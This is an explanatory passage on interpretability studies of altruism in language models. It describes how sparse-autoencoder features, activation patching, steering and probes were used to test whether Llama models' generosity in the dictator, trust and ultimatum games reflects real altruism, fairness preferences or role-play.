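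But 98% of the training explanations ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate and to use forward-looking language without the one causing the other. Liu and colleagues selected the explanations by their style rather than by the final move, and acknowledge that this only reduces the problem. Training another copy of the model on equally forward-looking explanations that end in defection would show whether the style or the final move mattered.

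### Finding generosity inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model for the source of a choice. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which mixes many signals together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often link a feature to a recognizable idea.

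Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B in the dictator game. They began with pairs of prompts that differed in one word, describing the player as either generous or selfish. The generous player gave 49.1% of the money on average and the selfish one 22.1%. With no persona, the model gave 46.4%, more than the 28% people typically give.

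In this first step, the model gave nearly as much without a persona as it did in the generous role, so its generosity did not depend on a character in the prompt. The results do not show whether the 46.4% reflects concern for the recipient, the habit of a helpful assistant, or the familiarity of an equal split.

Zhang and colleagues then selected the 2,048 features whose activity differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. To see which of them affected giving, they used activation patching. They kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the values from the selfish prompt, and vice versa.

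Two groups of features, 655 in all, accounted for nearly the whole effect. One group, of 328 features, tended to be active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Patching it lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the generous and selfish players. Patching a similar number of features associated with quick, intuitive tasks lowered giving by 1.0 point, and patching a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

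The researchers warn that their labels only summarize which benchmark tasks activate a feature, and do not imply that the model thinks in a fast and a slow way, as people are said to. The result therefore does not show that the model gives money away after deliberating.

Finally, the researchers combined the differences into a single direction, from selfish to generous, and added it to the model's activations under a prompt without a persona. Steering towards generosity shifted giving towards an equal split, and steering towards selfishness shifted it towards nothing. The same direction also changed play in other games. In the Trust Game, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with generous steering and fell to 2.8% with selfish steering. Answers to three numerical puzzles with no social content hardly changed, so steering did not simply make the model write larger numbers.

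In the Ultimatum Game, generous steering raised both the proposer's offers and the smallest offer the responder would accept. Inequity aversion or a general preference for equal splits explains these two effects better than altruism, which should make a responder accept smaller offers.

### Why internal evidence is stronger, and where it stops

When a persona prompt makes a model generous, the simplest explanation is that the model followed an instruction. In the steering experiments, the prompt contains no such instruction and is identical in every condition, so the change in giving must come from the change in activations. The comparison with random features shows that disturbing an arbitrary part of the model is not enough to produce this change. The effect also transfers to other games, which is further evidence that the direction represents something broader than an answer to the dictator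 game.

However, Zhang and colleagues found the direction by comparing a generous character with a selfish one, so adding it may make the model play the same role that the word "generous" would have. Their result shows that the model has an internal representation that controls giving, but not whether the model is generous or is portraying generosity.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared internal steering with prompts. Forty simulated responders, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, decided whether to accept offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. The researchers tried to make them more altruistic in three ways: by giving them a persona, by raising the activity of a feature linked to altruism, and by steering with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a trait in the model's activations,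 and researchers can use the direction it learns to steer the model.

Across this game and three other tasks, internal steering often changed behaviour more effectively than basic prompts did. The advantage shrank when Fan and colleagues added worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompts. Probes gave finer control over a trait chosen in advance, while the autoencoder could reveal traits the researchers had not thought to look for.

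The responder's role is a poor measure of altruism, though, because a player who cares about the proposer and a player who cares only about money should both accept a low offer. If an intervention makes a model accept 10 tokens, we can't tell from that choice alone whether the model became kinder or greedier. The dictator game avoids this problem.

The dictator game cannot test strategic reasoning, because the recipient has no move to predict. Steering may raise offers in the Ultimatum Game simply by making the model favour an equal split, without any prediction about the responder. Neither study looked for an internal representation of what the other player will do. If researchers found one, they could alter it so that the model predicted the responder would refuse anything below 40 dollars. If the model reasons strategically, it should then raise its Ultimatum Game offer to about 40 dollars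 but give no more than before in the dictator game.
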